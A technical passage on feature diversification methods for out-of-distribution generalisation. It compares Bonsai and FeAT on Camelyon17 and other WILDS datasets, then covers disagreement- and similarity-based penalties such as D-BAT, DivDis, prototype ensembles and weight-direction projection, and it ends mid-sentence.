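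Doing this directly would mean solving for λ\* in every round and merging the old and new features before the next. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst of several groups, avoids both steps. Because the costs are convex in w, von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. The worst mixture of groups also costs exactly as much as the worst single group, so

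R = min over w of maxᵢ Cᵢ(Φₖ, w).

Now apply DRO to the features as well:

R′_DRO = min over w and Φ of maxᵢ Cᵢ(Φ, w).

A weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest of them, so R′ ≤ R′_DRO. If R′_DRO is below R, then R′ is also below R, and the new network contains new features.

The argument does not require perfect training, only a network whose worst-group loss is below R. But the losses are training losses, so a network can also get below R by memorising the hard examples or learning a second spurious feature. The practical algorithm runs a fixed number of rounds without computing R, and uses validation data to stop each round before the network overfits.

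### The Bonsai algorithm

The algorithm takes a dataset D and a number of rounds K.

1. Train a network f₁ on all of D, starting from random weights, and stop when it begins to overfit. This is ERM with early stopping.
2. Divide D into A₁, the examples that f₁ classifies correctly, and B₁, the rest.
3. Train a second network f₂ from new random weights by DRO over A₁ and B₁. Each step computes the average loss on both groups and follows the gradient of the larger one.
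4. Divide all of D again into A₂ and B₂, according to f₂, and add both to the list of groups. A third round would therefore use four groups. Repeat until there are K networks.
5. Distil the K networks into one new network, with a linear final layer for each of them. The examples that every network classified correctly make up half of the distillation loss, and the remaining examples make up the other half.
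6. Keep the body of the new network as the representation and train a final layer on it, by ERM or with an OOD objective.

Zhang and colleagues call the first four steps *discovery* and the fifth *synthesis*. They split the data into right and wrong answers because this makes R high with very few groups, so the old features help little. The final layers in step 5 have to be linear because, if they were deep networks, the body could pass on the raw pixels unchanged and the layers could still reproduce every prediction.

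### Two rounds on ten examples

Suppose that ten objects belong to two classes. Each object is red or green, and round or square. Red and round both indicate the first class, while green and square indicate the second. Colour gives the right class for eight objects and shape for seven:

| Objects | Class indicated by colour | Class indicated by shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | right | right |
| 6–8 | right | wrong |
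| 9–10 | wrong | right |

**Round 1.** The lowest average loss is 0.50 using colour alone and 0.61 using shape alone. Suppose the first network learns colour and neglects shape. It classifies objects 1–8 correctly, so these form A₁, and objects 9 and 10 form B₁.

**Round 2.** If a network gives red objects a score of a and green ones a score of −a, its loss is log(1 + e^(−a)) on A₁ and log(1 + e^a) on B₁. Any change in a that lowers one loss raises the other. The worst-group loss is therefore lowest at a = 0, where both losses equal log 2, or 0.693. This is R for colour. Shape is right for five of the eight objects in A₁ and for both in B₁. If the network instead gives the two shapes scores of 0.51 and −0.51, its loss is 0.662 on A₁ and 0.470 on B₁. The worst-group loss is now below R, so the network must be using information that colour does not provide. A network that used both features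 could reach an even lower loss, but it would also follow shape wherever the two disagree.

The hardest mixture for colour gives the two groups equal weight, as AdaBoost would. Objects 9 and 10 then each count four times as much as any other object. Colour is right on 50% of the weighted data and shape on 81%. The objective must include A₁, because a network trained only on objects 9 and 10 could score perfectly by reversing colour, without learning a new feature.

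**Synthesis.** The second network misclassifies objects 6–8, which become B₂. The two networks agree on objects 1–5 and disagree on the other five. A representation of colour alone could not reproduce both sets of answers, so the distilled network has to represent both colour and shape. A final layer trained by ERM on these ten objects would still follow colour where the features conflict, because colour is right in three of those five cases.

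A third round would have to do well on both B₁ and B₂. More weight on colour lowers the loss on B₂ and raises it on B₁, and more weight on shape does the opposite. No weighted sum of the two features can bring the worst-group loss below 0.693. Unless the data contain a third useful feature, the network can only memorise the hard examples.

### Camelyon17 and the number of rounds

On Camelyon17, Zhang and colleagues trained a DenseNet121 for ten passes over the data in each discovery round and twenty in synthesis. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports an ERM run at nearly the same settings that classified 96.8% of the training patches correctly. At that rate, B₁ would contain about 9,700 of the 302,436 patches. If the two groups had equal total weight, each patch in B₁ would count about 30 times as much as a patch in A₁.

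The figures below are accuracies at the fifth hospital over five runs, with settings chosen on the training hospitals:

| Model | Accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Network from round 1 (ERM) | 66.6% (9.8) |
| Network from round 2 | 73.2% (5.7) |
| Network from round 3 | 61.8% (10.2) |
| Two rounds distilled, representation frozen | 78.2% (2.6) |
| Two rounds distilled, all weights trained further | 72.8% (3.2) |
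| Three rounds distilled, representation frozen | 72.9% (5.3) |

The two-round representation did better than either of the networks it came from, which suggests that the final layer was combining features from both. Including the third network, which was weaker, lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the third round's features predict less well and that synthesis has to fit more features, including poor ones, into a network of the same size. Later features might be poor because, as with the ten objects, each round adds groups on which the earlier features fail, and eventually there may be little useful left to learn.

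With only five runs, these differences are quite uncertain. Based on the standard deviations across runs, the 11.6-point gain from ERM to the two-round representation has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the loss from the third round has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Both differences are about two to two and a half standard errors, which makes them suggestive but not conclusive. The fall in the spread between runs is as notable as the rise in the mean.

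As with joined networks, training the final layer with an OOD objective made almost no difference. Three such objectives scored between 77.8% and 78.0% on the frozen two-round representation, and 69.6% on a frozen ERM representation.

The synthesis phase is more sensitive to training settings. Zhang and colleagues used almost no weight decay in it. With the benchmark's usual amount, the distilled network reproduced 93.9% of its teachers' predictions on the training data instead of 99.7%. Accuracy at the fifth hospital fell to 75.2%, and its standard deviation rose to 7.8 points. This agrees with Zhang and Bottou's later finding that weight decay removes features a network does not need for its current task.

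### FeAT: keeping one network throughout

Bonsai trains a new network in every round, and only the synthesis step tests whether one network can hold all the features. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proposes Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), which keeps a single network and adds features to it. FeAT is meant to run before training with an OOD objective because, in the paper's analysis, such training rarely adds features that the network lacks at the start.

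The network has a body φ, which computes the features, and gets a new final layer wₖ in each round. FeAT maintains two lists of groups. The augmentation list Gᵃ holds the full training set and, for each earlier round, the examples that the network got wrong. The retention list Gʳ holds the examples that it got right. Writing ℓ(D; w, φ) for the average loss on group D, the objective in round k is

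ℓ_FeAT = max over Dᵢᵃ in Gᵃ of ℓ(Dᵢᵃ; wₖ, φ) + λ Σ over Dᵢʳ in Gʳ of ℓ(Dᵢʳ; wᵢ, φ).

The first term is DRO on the examples not yet learned, using the new final layer. The second term applies each old final layer wᵢ to the examples it previously classified correctly. If training damages a feature that wᵢ uses, this loss rises. The constant λ controls how strongly FeAT protects the old features and is unrelated to the mixture weights in Bonsai.

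In the first round, the augmentation list contains only the full training set and the retention list is empty, so FeAT begins as ERM. After each round, it divides the training set into correctly and incorrectly classified examples, extends both lists, attaches a new randomly initialized final layer and continues training the same body. If the new classifier's training accuracy is below a threshold, FeAT discards that round and stops. The finished classifier uses the average of the final layers.

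In the ten-object example, the model would have to do well in the second round on all ten objects and on objects 9 and 10 separately, while the first round's final layer would still have to classify objects 1–8 by colour. The body would therefore have to represent both features at once, without a separate synthesis phase.

Storing every group and every final layer takes a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments with a lighter version, iFeAT, that keeps only those from the latest round. This makes the stopping rule more important. After a round that learned shape, the latest errors are on objects 6–8, and colour classifies all of these correctly, so a third round can relearn colour.

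Something like this happened on ColoredMNIST, where OOD accuracy went from 11% to 71% and back to 10% over three rounds. These accuracies are consistent with the network using colour, then the digit, then colour again. Chen and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the training set plus accuracy on the retained examples was below 130%. The third round's sum was 128.8%, so they rejected that round. On a variant of the dataset where the digit predicts better than colour, the third round was the best, and they kept it because its sum was 134.1%. Both sums are close to the threshold, and the method doesn't guarantee that 130% would suit another dataset.

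### Results on six WILDS datasets

Chen and colleagues compared ERM, Bonsai and FeAT on Camelyon17 and five other WILDS datasets. The table gives the scores for models whose final layer was trained by ERM, with standard deviations in brackets. The scores are over ten runs on Camelyon17 and three on each of the others.

| Dataset and task | Measure | ERM | Bonsai | FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours | Accuracy, % | 74.3 (6.0) | 74.0 (5.3) | 77.8 (2.5) |
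| CivilComments: toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy, % | 55.5 (1.8) | 63.3 (3.5) | 68.1 (2.3) |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Worst-region accuracy, % | 33.6 (1.0) | 31.9 (0.5) | 33.1 (0.8) |
| iWildCam: animals in camera traps | Macro F1 | 28.2 (0.8) | 28.3 (1.1) | 28.5 (0.7) |
| Amazon: star ratings of reviews | 10th-percentile accuracy, % | 51.1 (0.6) | 48.6 (0.6) | 52.9 (0.6) |
| RxRx1: genetic treatments of cells | Accuracy, % | 30.2 (0.1) | 24.2 (0.4) | 30.7 (0.4) |

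Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. The Amazon measure is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

FeAT has only one gain over ERM that is both large and clearly outside the noise, 12.6 points on CivilComments with a standard error of about 1.7. When the final layer is trained with GroupDRO, an OOD objective that applies DRO to known groups, the gain shrinks to 1.8 points, with ERM features scoring 69.5% and FeAT features 71.3%. That is still several standard errors, but someone who has the group labels gains far more from using them than from changing the features.

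On Amazon, FeAT leads by 1.8 points, about three and a half standard errors. The test set has 75 reviews from each of 1,334 reviewers, so one more correct review raises a reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 points, and FeAT's gain is only slightly larger than that. On Camelyon17, FeAT leads by 3.5 points with a standard error of 2.0, which could be chance. It also led with each of the four OOD objectives on that dataset, but these comparisons reuse features from the same training procedures, so the five results are not independent confirmations. On FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1, three runs show no clear difference between FeAT and ERM.

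Bonsai's results are more mixed. It beat ERM by 7.8 points on CivilComments, though with a large spread. It trailed ERM by 2.5 points on Amazon and 6.0 on RxRx1, both well outside the noise. On Camelyon17, where Zhang and colleagues reported a gain of more than 11 points, it did no better than ERM.

In a further test on Camelyon17, Chen and colleagues refitted the final layer on a random sample of patches from both the training hospitals and the fifth hospital. The ERM features then reached 95.1%, Bonsai's 95.2% and FeAT's 95.3%. Ordinary ERM features evidently contain enough information when the final layer is fitted partly on the fifth hospital's patches. The additional rounds may therefore help mainly by making useful features easier to pick out with data from the training hospitals alone. Zhang and colleagues had concluded that ERM's representation was not rich enough, but they had fitted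 the final layer only on the training hospitals, so their test could not show whether the information was missing or present but unused.

### Why the two papers disagree about Bonsai

The two groups used the same dataset, architecture and number of discovery rounds. Much else was different:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
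| Weight decay | 0.01, and almost none in synthesis | None |
| Steps in each discovery round | About 94,500 | 5,000 |
| Length of synthesis | Two rounds' worth | One round's worth |
| Accuracy with settings chosen on the fourth hospital: ERM | 70.2% (8.7) | 74.3% (6.0) |
| Accuracy with settings chosen on the fourth hospital: Bonsai | 78.6% (2.6) | 74.0% (5.3) |

How the settings were chosen explains part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues' usual ERM figure of 66.6% comes from choosing settings on the training hospitals. When they chose settings on the fourth hospital, as Chen and colleagues did, ERM rose to 70.2% and Bonsai's lead fell from 11.6 to 8.4 points.

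Training length is probably the largest difference. With batches of 32, one pass over the training patches takes about 9,450 steps, so 10,000 steps cover the data only about once. The settings table in Chen and colleagues lists roughly ten passes, which is inconsistent with its batch size. Going by the step count, each of Bonsai's discovery rounds covered about half the data, at a tenth of the original learning rate. The right-and-wrong groups would then have come from a barely trained network, whose errors may have little to do with any particular feature.

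Shorter synthesis could also matter. Zhang and colleagues had found that a distilled network that reproduced its teachers imperfectly scored 75.2% with a wide spread, close to Bonsai's result in the re-run. Chen and colleagues shortened synthesis because they found that running it longer caused overfitting and lowered performance. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

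Training without weight decay may have helped the ERM baseline by leaving it with more features. Other ERM results on the fifth hospital are lower. Koh and colleagues reported 70.3%, and the 2026 run at settings close to theirs scored 67.3%. *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024), which also tests methods on WILDS, reports 65.2% over 20 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.1 points. These baselines span nine points, more than the gain usually claimed for a new method.

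Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. With selection on the fourth hospital, Bonsai's gain over ERM was 8.4 points (standard error about 4.1) in Zhang and colleagues' runs and −0.3 points (standard error about 2.5) in Chen and colleagues' runs. These estimates differ by less than two standard errors of the difference, so they conflict less than the headline figures suggest.

On RxRx1, Bonsai lost six points and hardly varied between runs, so chance cannot explain the loss. The task has 1,139 classes, so synthesis has to reproduce far more detailed predictions than on Camelyon17. Memory limits also forced Chen and colleagues to use smaller batches for Bonsai. Their settings table lists ten rounds for this dataset, far more than the two that worked best on Camelyon17. But it also lists ten steps per round, which cannot add up to the stated total of 20,000. They attribute Bonsai's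 poor results to its repeated restarts and to the separation of discovery from synthesis. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately from the other differences.

More recent papers have not settled the matter, because they reuse the same numbers. *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on FeAT by adding noise to the parts of an image that a second network marks as unimportant. It reports 80.7% to 81.9% on Camelyon17, but takes the FeAT and ERM figures it compares against from Chen and colleagues. The split it describes also differs in size from the standard one.

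*Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Bonsai as its main competitor. Its Bonsai accuracies on Camelyon17 match Chen and colleagues' to the second decimal place, and it wrongly describes Bonsai as a tree-based method for saving computation. *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shares two authors with the FeAT paper, and nearly all its WILDS baselines match that paper's table. The only direct comparison behind all these figures therefore comes from the group that proposed FeAT.

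Methods suited to the particular shift improve Camelyon17 results much more than either algorithm does. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) used a physical model of staining to re-render every image with the stain colours of a single training patch. On a held-out hospital, this raised AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one, from 0.754 to 0.984, and the spread between runs almost vanished. Standardising the colour channels of each image separately worked equally well. The supernova study used contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image without using labels. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network reached 91.4% accuracy.

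### Computing cost

Zhang and colleagues' two-round Bonsai procedure takes forty passes in total, ten for each discovery round and twenty for synthesis, while ERM takes ten. The second round also takes more computation per step because it computes the loss on two groups. Training twenty separate networks for ten passes each would take two hundred passes. Bonsai also leaves just one network of ordinary size to run at test time.

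FeAT reduces training time further by continuing to train the same network. Chen and colleagues measured training times of 56 minutes for ERM, 101 for FeAT and 215 for Bonsai on Camelyon17, and 24, 28 and 58 hours respectively on CivilComments. FeAT and Bonsai each used about 52% of the graphics card's memory on Camelyon17, compared with 23% for ERM. The full version of FeAT would need more memory with every round, because each new group adds another batch to every step, while iFeAT's memory use stays constant after the second round.

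These downsides are small compared with the variation between runs. With the compute that two-round Bonsai uses on Camelyon17, a user could train nearly four ERM networks and join their features. Zhang and Bottou's results for two and five joined networks suggest that this would bring much of the same gain. A comparison at equal compute, with the same learning rate and selection rule, would show more clearly whether the deliberate search does better than joining ERM networks.

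### When the first round makes no mistakes

Both algorithms rely on errors from earlier rounds. If the first network classifies every training example correctly, B₁ is empty and the second round has nothing to emphasise. Zhang and colleagues argued that no further rounds are needed in this case, because features that are perfectly accurate on the training and validation data of all environments are already invariant across those environments.

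That is true of the environments seen in training, but it is not enough, because later rounds can find a second feature only if the first one misclassifies some training examples. Networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR classify every example correctly by the digit alone, so Bonsai would stop after the first round with a network that fails when the digit becomes random.

Leng and colleagues proved a version of this for FeAT. If ERM's average loss on n training examples is below a fixed constant divided by n, FeAT learns nothing that ERM did not. For cross-entropy with two classes, a misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, so an average loss below (log 2)/n means ERM classified every training example correctly. They also tested a version of ColoredMNIST with an extreme correlation between colour and label. Bonsai could not proceed because its group of errors was empty. With a final layer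 trained by VREx, FeAT features scored 49.7% and ERM features 49.0%, no better than guessing.

A few training errors may not help, because the examples may be mislabelled. DRO would then give the wrong labels as much weight as all the correct ones together, and the model could reduce the loss on them only by memorising them. Early stopping limits this memorisation but does not teach the model a new feature. Barsbey and colleagues' high learning rates also depend on training errors. When the shortcut never fails in training, something other than the labels has to push the model to learn a different feature, such as a penalty on similarity between models.

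## Penalising models for being alike

Even when a shortcut never fails in training, a second model can learn something else if the loss compares it with the first model as well as with the labels. Methods of this kind minimise some version of

loss on the training labels + λ × similarity to the other models,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. They differ in how they measure similarity. That choice determines what data they need, and also how a model can lower the penalty without learning anything useful.

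### Input gradients

The *input gradient* of a classifier is the vector of slopes of its score with respect to each input value. A classifier that uses only the digit in an MNIST-CIFAR image has a slope of zero at every pixel of the photograph. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many classifiers at once and penalised pairs whose input gradients point the same way. For classifiers gᵢ and gⱼ, the similarity at a training input h is the dot product

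δᵢⱼ(h) = ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h),

where each gradient is that of the classifier's highest-scoring class. The penalty sums this over all pairs of classifiers and all training inputs. A digit classifier and a photograph classifier add nothing to it, because their non-zero slopes are at different pixels.

A classifier's slope affects its out-of-distribution predictions because, close to a training example, a prediction is roughly the prediction at the example plus the slope times the distance moved. The labels fix the prediction at the example, so classifiers with different slopes diverge as the input moves away from the training data.

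The method needs no data beyond the training set, but it doesn't indicate which classifier to use. Teney and colleagues therefore report the classifier in each collection that does best on the test data, which is the one a perfect selection rule would choose.

Their main test extends MNIST-CIFAR to collages of four images, adding house numbers from a collection called SVHN and clothing from Fashion-MNIST. In training, each of the four blocks is enough to identify the label. Each test set keeps one block informative and randomises the other three. The figures are accuracies in per cent for the best model on each test set:

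| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, different seeds only | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Upper bound: only this block informative in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

All 32 models trained with different seeds relied on the digit block. Dropout and spectral decoupling hardly helped, leaving accuracy on the other three blocks at 55% or less. With the similarity penalty, each block had some models that relied on it, and a model that did well on one block usually did poorly on the rest.

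Gains on natural photographs were much smaller. On a dataset of human activities whose settings change at test time (for example, climbing on rock in training and on ice at test), the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. Spectral decoupling reached 67.0%, so a suitable single-model penalty did about as well. On PACS, the best of 64 rose from 82.9% to 84.2%, averaged over the four styles. The baseline was also the best of 64 picked on test data, so it had the same chance to benefit from luck. The best PACS model also transferred better to photographs from another collection, where its average area under the curve for detecting horses and people was 79.7, against 74.6 for the baseline.

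### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Comparing predictions is more direct than comparing slopes, but on the training data every good model should make the same predictions. Models need other inputs on which to disagree, and these can be unlabelled. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, which trains a first model by ERM and then trains a second to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. With two classes, the penalty on an unlabelled input is

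A = −log[p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to each class. The bracket is the probability that labels drawn independently from the two predictions would differ. If both models give 90% to the same class, it equals 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives 90% to the other class, it equals 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

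D-BAT is justified by a worst-case argument. The labels of the new inputs are unknown, but suppose some function fits both the training data and the new data. Of all the functions that fit the training data, take the one that disagrees most with the first model on the new inputs. The first model's loss on the new data cannot exceed its loss against that function, which D-BAT trains the second model to approximate. Pagliardini and colleagues also proved a result for a simple case in which two binary features, such as colour and shape, both match the label throughout training. If the first model uses colour, the second will use shape, provided the unlabelled data contain the two features in other combinations.

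Disagreement alone does not guarantee a different feature, as Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) pointed out in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. A model could reverse every answer of the first model on the unlabelled inputs while still using the same features. Their method, DivDis, trains several final layers, or heads, on one shared network and makes their predictions statistically independent. It penalises the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data:

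I = Σ p(a, b) · log[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of inputs for which one head predicts a and the other predicts b. Suppose that each head assigns 50 of 100 inputs to each class. Independent heads would produce each of the four combinations 25 times, giving I = 0. Heads that always agree and heads that always disagree both reach the maximum, log 2, so reversing the answers gains nothing. A second term keeps the proportions of predicted labels close to an expected value, which prevents a head from predicting one class for everything. A few labelled target examples then decide which head to use.

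Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled data from the test distribution and from elsewhere. For MNIST-CIFAR, "elsewhere" meant photographs of other things, such as frogs and cats. For Camelyon17 it meant the validation hospital. The accuracies are for the better of two models, chosen on validation data:

| Test set | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
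|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| MNIST joined with Fashion-MNIST | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of household object in four styles, D-BAT changed accuracy by less than a point.

DivDis scored over 75% on MNIST-CIFAR. The *Waterbirds* dataset consists of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and in a version called Waterbirds-CC, the background always matches the bird in training. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two ordinary networks. Lee and colleagues' implementation of the input-gradient penalty reached 33.4%, but it used only two models, and Teney and colleagues had found that the method benefits from dozens.

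On Camelyon17, DivDis scored 90.4% using unlabelled patches. Both methods scored far above the roughly 78% that Bonsai and FeAT reached, but Bonsai and FeAT had no unlabelled patches from another hospital. The extra data cannot explain the whole gap, since five other methods that used unlabelled patches scored between 67.7% and 86.7%. It is unclear why disagreement helped, because the stain is not a shortcut to the label here.

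The advantage is less clear when the shortcut sometimes fails in training. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the task is to recognise hair colour and the shortcut is gender. When group labels were available for choosing the settings, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% and Just Train Twice 81.1%. Without them, DivDis stayed at 55.0% and Just Train Twice fell to 40.6%.

### How much the unlabelled data matter

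*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines how both methods depend on their unlabelled data. It defines the *spurious ratio* r as the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut gives the correct label.

At r = 0 in MNIST-CIFAR, every unlabelled image has a zero above a truck or a one above an automobile. If the first model uses the digit, a second model that uses the photograph contradicts it on every one of these images. D-BAT rewards this disagreement, but DivDis penalises it, because the predictions of two models that always disagree have as much mutual information as those of two models that always agree.

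At r = 0.5, the digits are random, so a photograph classifier agrees with the first model half the time. DivDis favours this classifier because its predictions are independent of the first model's. D-BAT pushes the second model to disagree on the other half as well, even where this conflicts with the training labels. At r = 1, the two features are perfectly correlated in the unlabelled data, as they are in the training data, and neither method can separate them.

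Benoit and colleagues proved these results for D-BAT and a sequential version of DivDis, using linear classifiers in two dimensions. They found the same optima on MNIST-CIFAR, where moving away from a method's best ratio lowered accuracy by as much as 30 points. Retuning the weight of the penalty did not make up for the lost accuracy.

The difference was much smaller on faces. On a version of CelebA in which gender always matches hair colour in training, D-BAT scored 84.6% at r = 0 and 82.8% at r = 0.5, while the sequential version of DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%. At r = 1, D-BAT fell to 74.6% and DivDis to 73.2%. On these data, having some examples that break the correlation mattered far more than having them in the ideal proportion.

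Pagliardini and colleagues had partly anticipated the criticism. Their theorem assumes suitable unlabelled data, and they warned that a bad choice of data can introduce a new shortcut. Their MNIST-CIFAR test also shows that D-BAT can work when r is not at its optimum. The digits were random, so r was 0.5, and accuracy still rose from 50% to 73.3%.

### Architecture and pretraining

The second part of the criticism concerns the network itself. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, and always took the best model that each method produced. The table gives four of these combinations. Scores are worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracies for Office-Home, in per cent:

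| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ERM / D-BAT / DivDis | Office-Home: ERM / D-BAT / DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 8.6 / 15.0 / 25.0 | 10.4 / 9.5 / 7.0 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet with labels | 30.1 / 67.7 / 70.5 | 58.3 / 58.2 / 55.9 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet with labels | 33.1 / 57.2 / 22.7 | 75.9 / 79.2 / 70.7 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet without labels | 11.9 / 55.5 / 38.9 | 61.2 / 61.9 / 47.9 |

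With a pretrained ResNet50, both penalties more than doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC. With a vision transformer pretrained on labels, DivDis did worse than ERM. On Office-Home, replacing the ResNet50 with that transformer raised ERM's accuracy by almost 18 points, while D-BAT added at most about three points in any of the four cases. Diversity may have helped so little there because Office-Home wasn't built to contain a perfect shortcut.

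DivDis scored 70.5% on Waterbirds-CC in Benoit and colleagues' experiments and 82.4% in Lee and colleagues' paper. The figures are not directly comparable because Benoit and colleagues used a different copy of Waterbirds and turned off the random image alterations that DivDis normally uses in training.

A further experiment showed that the best architecture can depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They also used two artificial labellings of the images, one that a multilayer perceptron (MLP) learns more readily than the true grouping and one that a ResNet18 does. They trained only on images where all three labellings agree, so that each network would start with its own shortcut. When the unlabelled data reversed the MLP's shortcut, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the MLP and 56.7% with the ResNet18. When the unlabelled data reversed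 the ResNet18's shortcut instead, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. The experiment does not show how common such changes in the best architecture are.

Adding more models didn't solve these problems. On Waterbirds-CC with the vision transformer, D-BAT's second model scored 57.1%, while its third, fourth and fifth scored around 45%. DivDis got worse with many heads, possibly because averaging the penalty over all pairs of heads makes it harder to optimise. Larger collections of models did learn more features on Teney and colleagues' collages. The collages have four separate features, while Waterbirds-CC has one known shortcut and one intended feature.

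### Classifier prototypes

To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, applied the diversity penalty only to the final classifier. They train a network by ERM, freeze its representation f and replace the final layer with *prototypes*, which are learned points that each stand for a class. The probability of a class falls with the distance from its prototype:

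P(y | x) ∝ exp(−D(f(x), p_y)),

where D is a scaled distance between vectors of unit length. The method trains 15 prototypes for each class, one after another, and averages the predictions. A new prototype pays a penalty proportional to its overlap with the earlier prototypes of its class,

Σⱼ |p_new · pⱼ|.

Each one also trains on a different random subset of the data, with equal numbers from each class.

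Since the representation is frozen, the method can only make classifiers use different combinations of the features that ERM has already learned, and cannot add new ones. It needs labelled examples held back from the original training, but no unlabelled data.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.9% with ERM to 94.1% on Waterbirds, from 66.5% to 84.6% on CelebA, and from 53.3% to 63.0% on Living17, which tests models on unfamiliar subtypes of familiar animal classes. On CivilComments it fell from 69.4% to 68.9%. To and colleagues describe these as results without group annotations, but they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, which normally requires group labels.

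Much of the gain comes from refitting the classifier on held-out data. In a comparison using a less thoroughly trained network, ERM scored 69.1% on Waterbirds, refitting an ordinary linear layer raised this to 89.0%, and the prototypes reached 91.0%. On CelebA the figures were 57.6%, 73.7% and 81.9%, so the prototypes added more there.

To and colleagues also tested the sources of diversity separately, this time with group labels. When all the prototypes trained on the same subset, adding more of them soon stopped helping. Training them on different random subsets worked better, and adding the penalty to this worked best. Overall, having several prototypes helped modestly. Across four datasets, going from one prototype per class to 15 improved worst-group accuracy by 3.7% in relative terms, and going to 40 gave no further improvement.

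### Directions in the weights

Yunis looked for a method that needs neither unlabelled data nor a pretrained network. The idea is to stop a new network from using the strongest directions in an earlier network's weights. Strictly speaking this is a constraint on training and not a penalty in the loss. Singular value decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which vᵢ is a direction in the layer's input, uᵢ is the resulting direction in its output and σᵢ is the strength of the connection. After a round of training, Yunis stores the three strongest input directions of nearly every weight matrix as the columns of a matrix V. Training then restarts from new random weights on the same data, with every gradient changed to

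∇W ← ∇W(I − VVᵀ).

This removes the part of the update that lies along the stored directions. The same projection applies to the weights, and V grows after each round.

Yunis tried this on MNIST-CIFAR with a four-layer MLP for up to 50 rounds. To measure which half of the image a network used, he or she swapped either the digits or the photographs between the two classes and kept the labels unchanged. In early rounds, swapping the digits produced almost 100% error and swapping the photographs made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced more than 70% error and swapping the digits less than 50%. The projection had made the later networks rely on the photographs without using training errors or unlabelled data.

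In the first round, the strongest directions of the first layer looked like digit detectors. In the middle rounds they showed finer and finer curves from the digits, and a clear response to the photographs appeared only in later rounds. A method that removes features in order of strength may therefore have to remove many variants of a simple feature before it reaches a complex one. The later networks also made more mistakes on ordinary validation images.

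A linear probe trained to distinguish automobiles from trucks using the middle layers of five networks gave weaker evidence. It scored 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3%, with an uncertainty of 3.9 points, for those from late rounds. Yunis notes that the probe was large enough to learn a good deal by itself.

Two comparisons suggest that the matrix structure matters. When Yunis flattened the weights into one long vector and made the gradients orthogonal to that vector, the networks kept using the digits, probably because orthogonality is trivial to satisfy in so many dimensions. Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker directions larger updates than usual, did not make the network use the photographs either.

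### Similarity between representations

The projection did not carry over to larger image models. Yunis trained ResNet18 networks on small ImageNet pictures and tested their joined representations with a linear probe on CIFAR-100. The baseline was CAT:

| Representation | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (uncertainty) |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% (0.6) |
| Ten networks, different seeds (CAT) | 29.8% (0.4) |
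| Ten networks, projection | 30.4% (0.3) |
| Ten networks, penalty on similar representations | 35.7% (0.3) |

Two networks can have orthogonal weights and still compute the same features. Suppose an edge detector is the first unit of a hidden layer in one network and the second unit in another. A later layer then reads the same feature along orthogonal directions, (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second. Consistent with this, Yunis found that the projected networks were about as similar to each other as the networks that differed only in seed.

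The replacement is a penalty based on *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a measure that ignores the order of the units. Pass the same batch of images through two networks and let the rows of X and Y hold their centred representations. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then record how similar each network makes every pair of images, and

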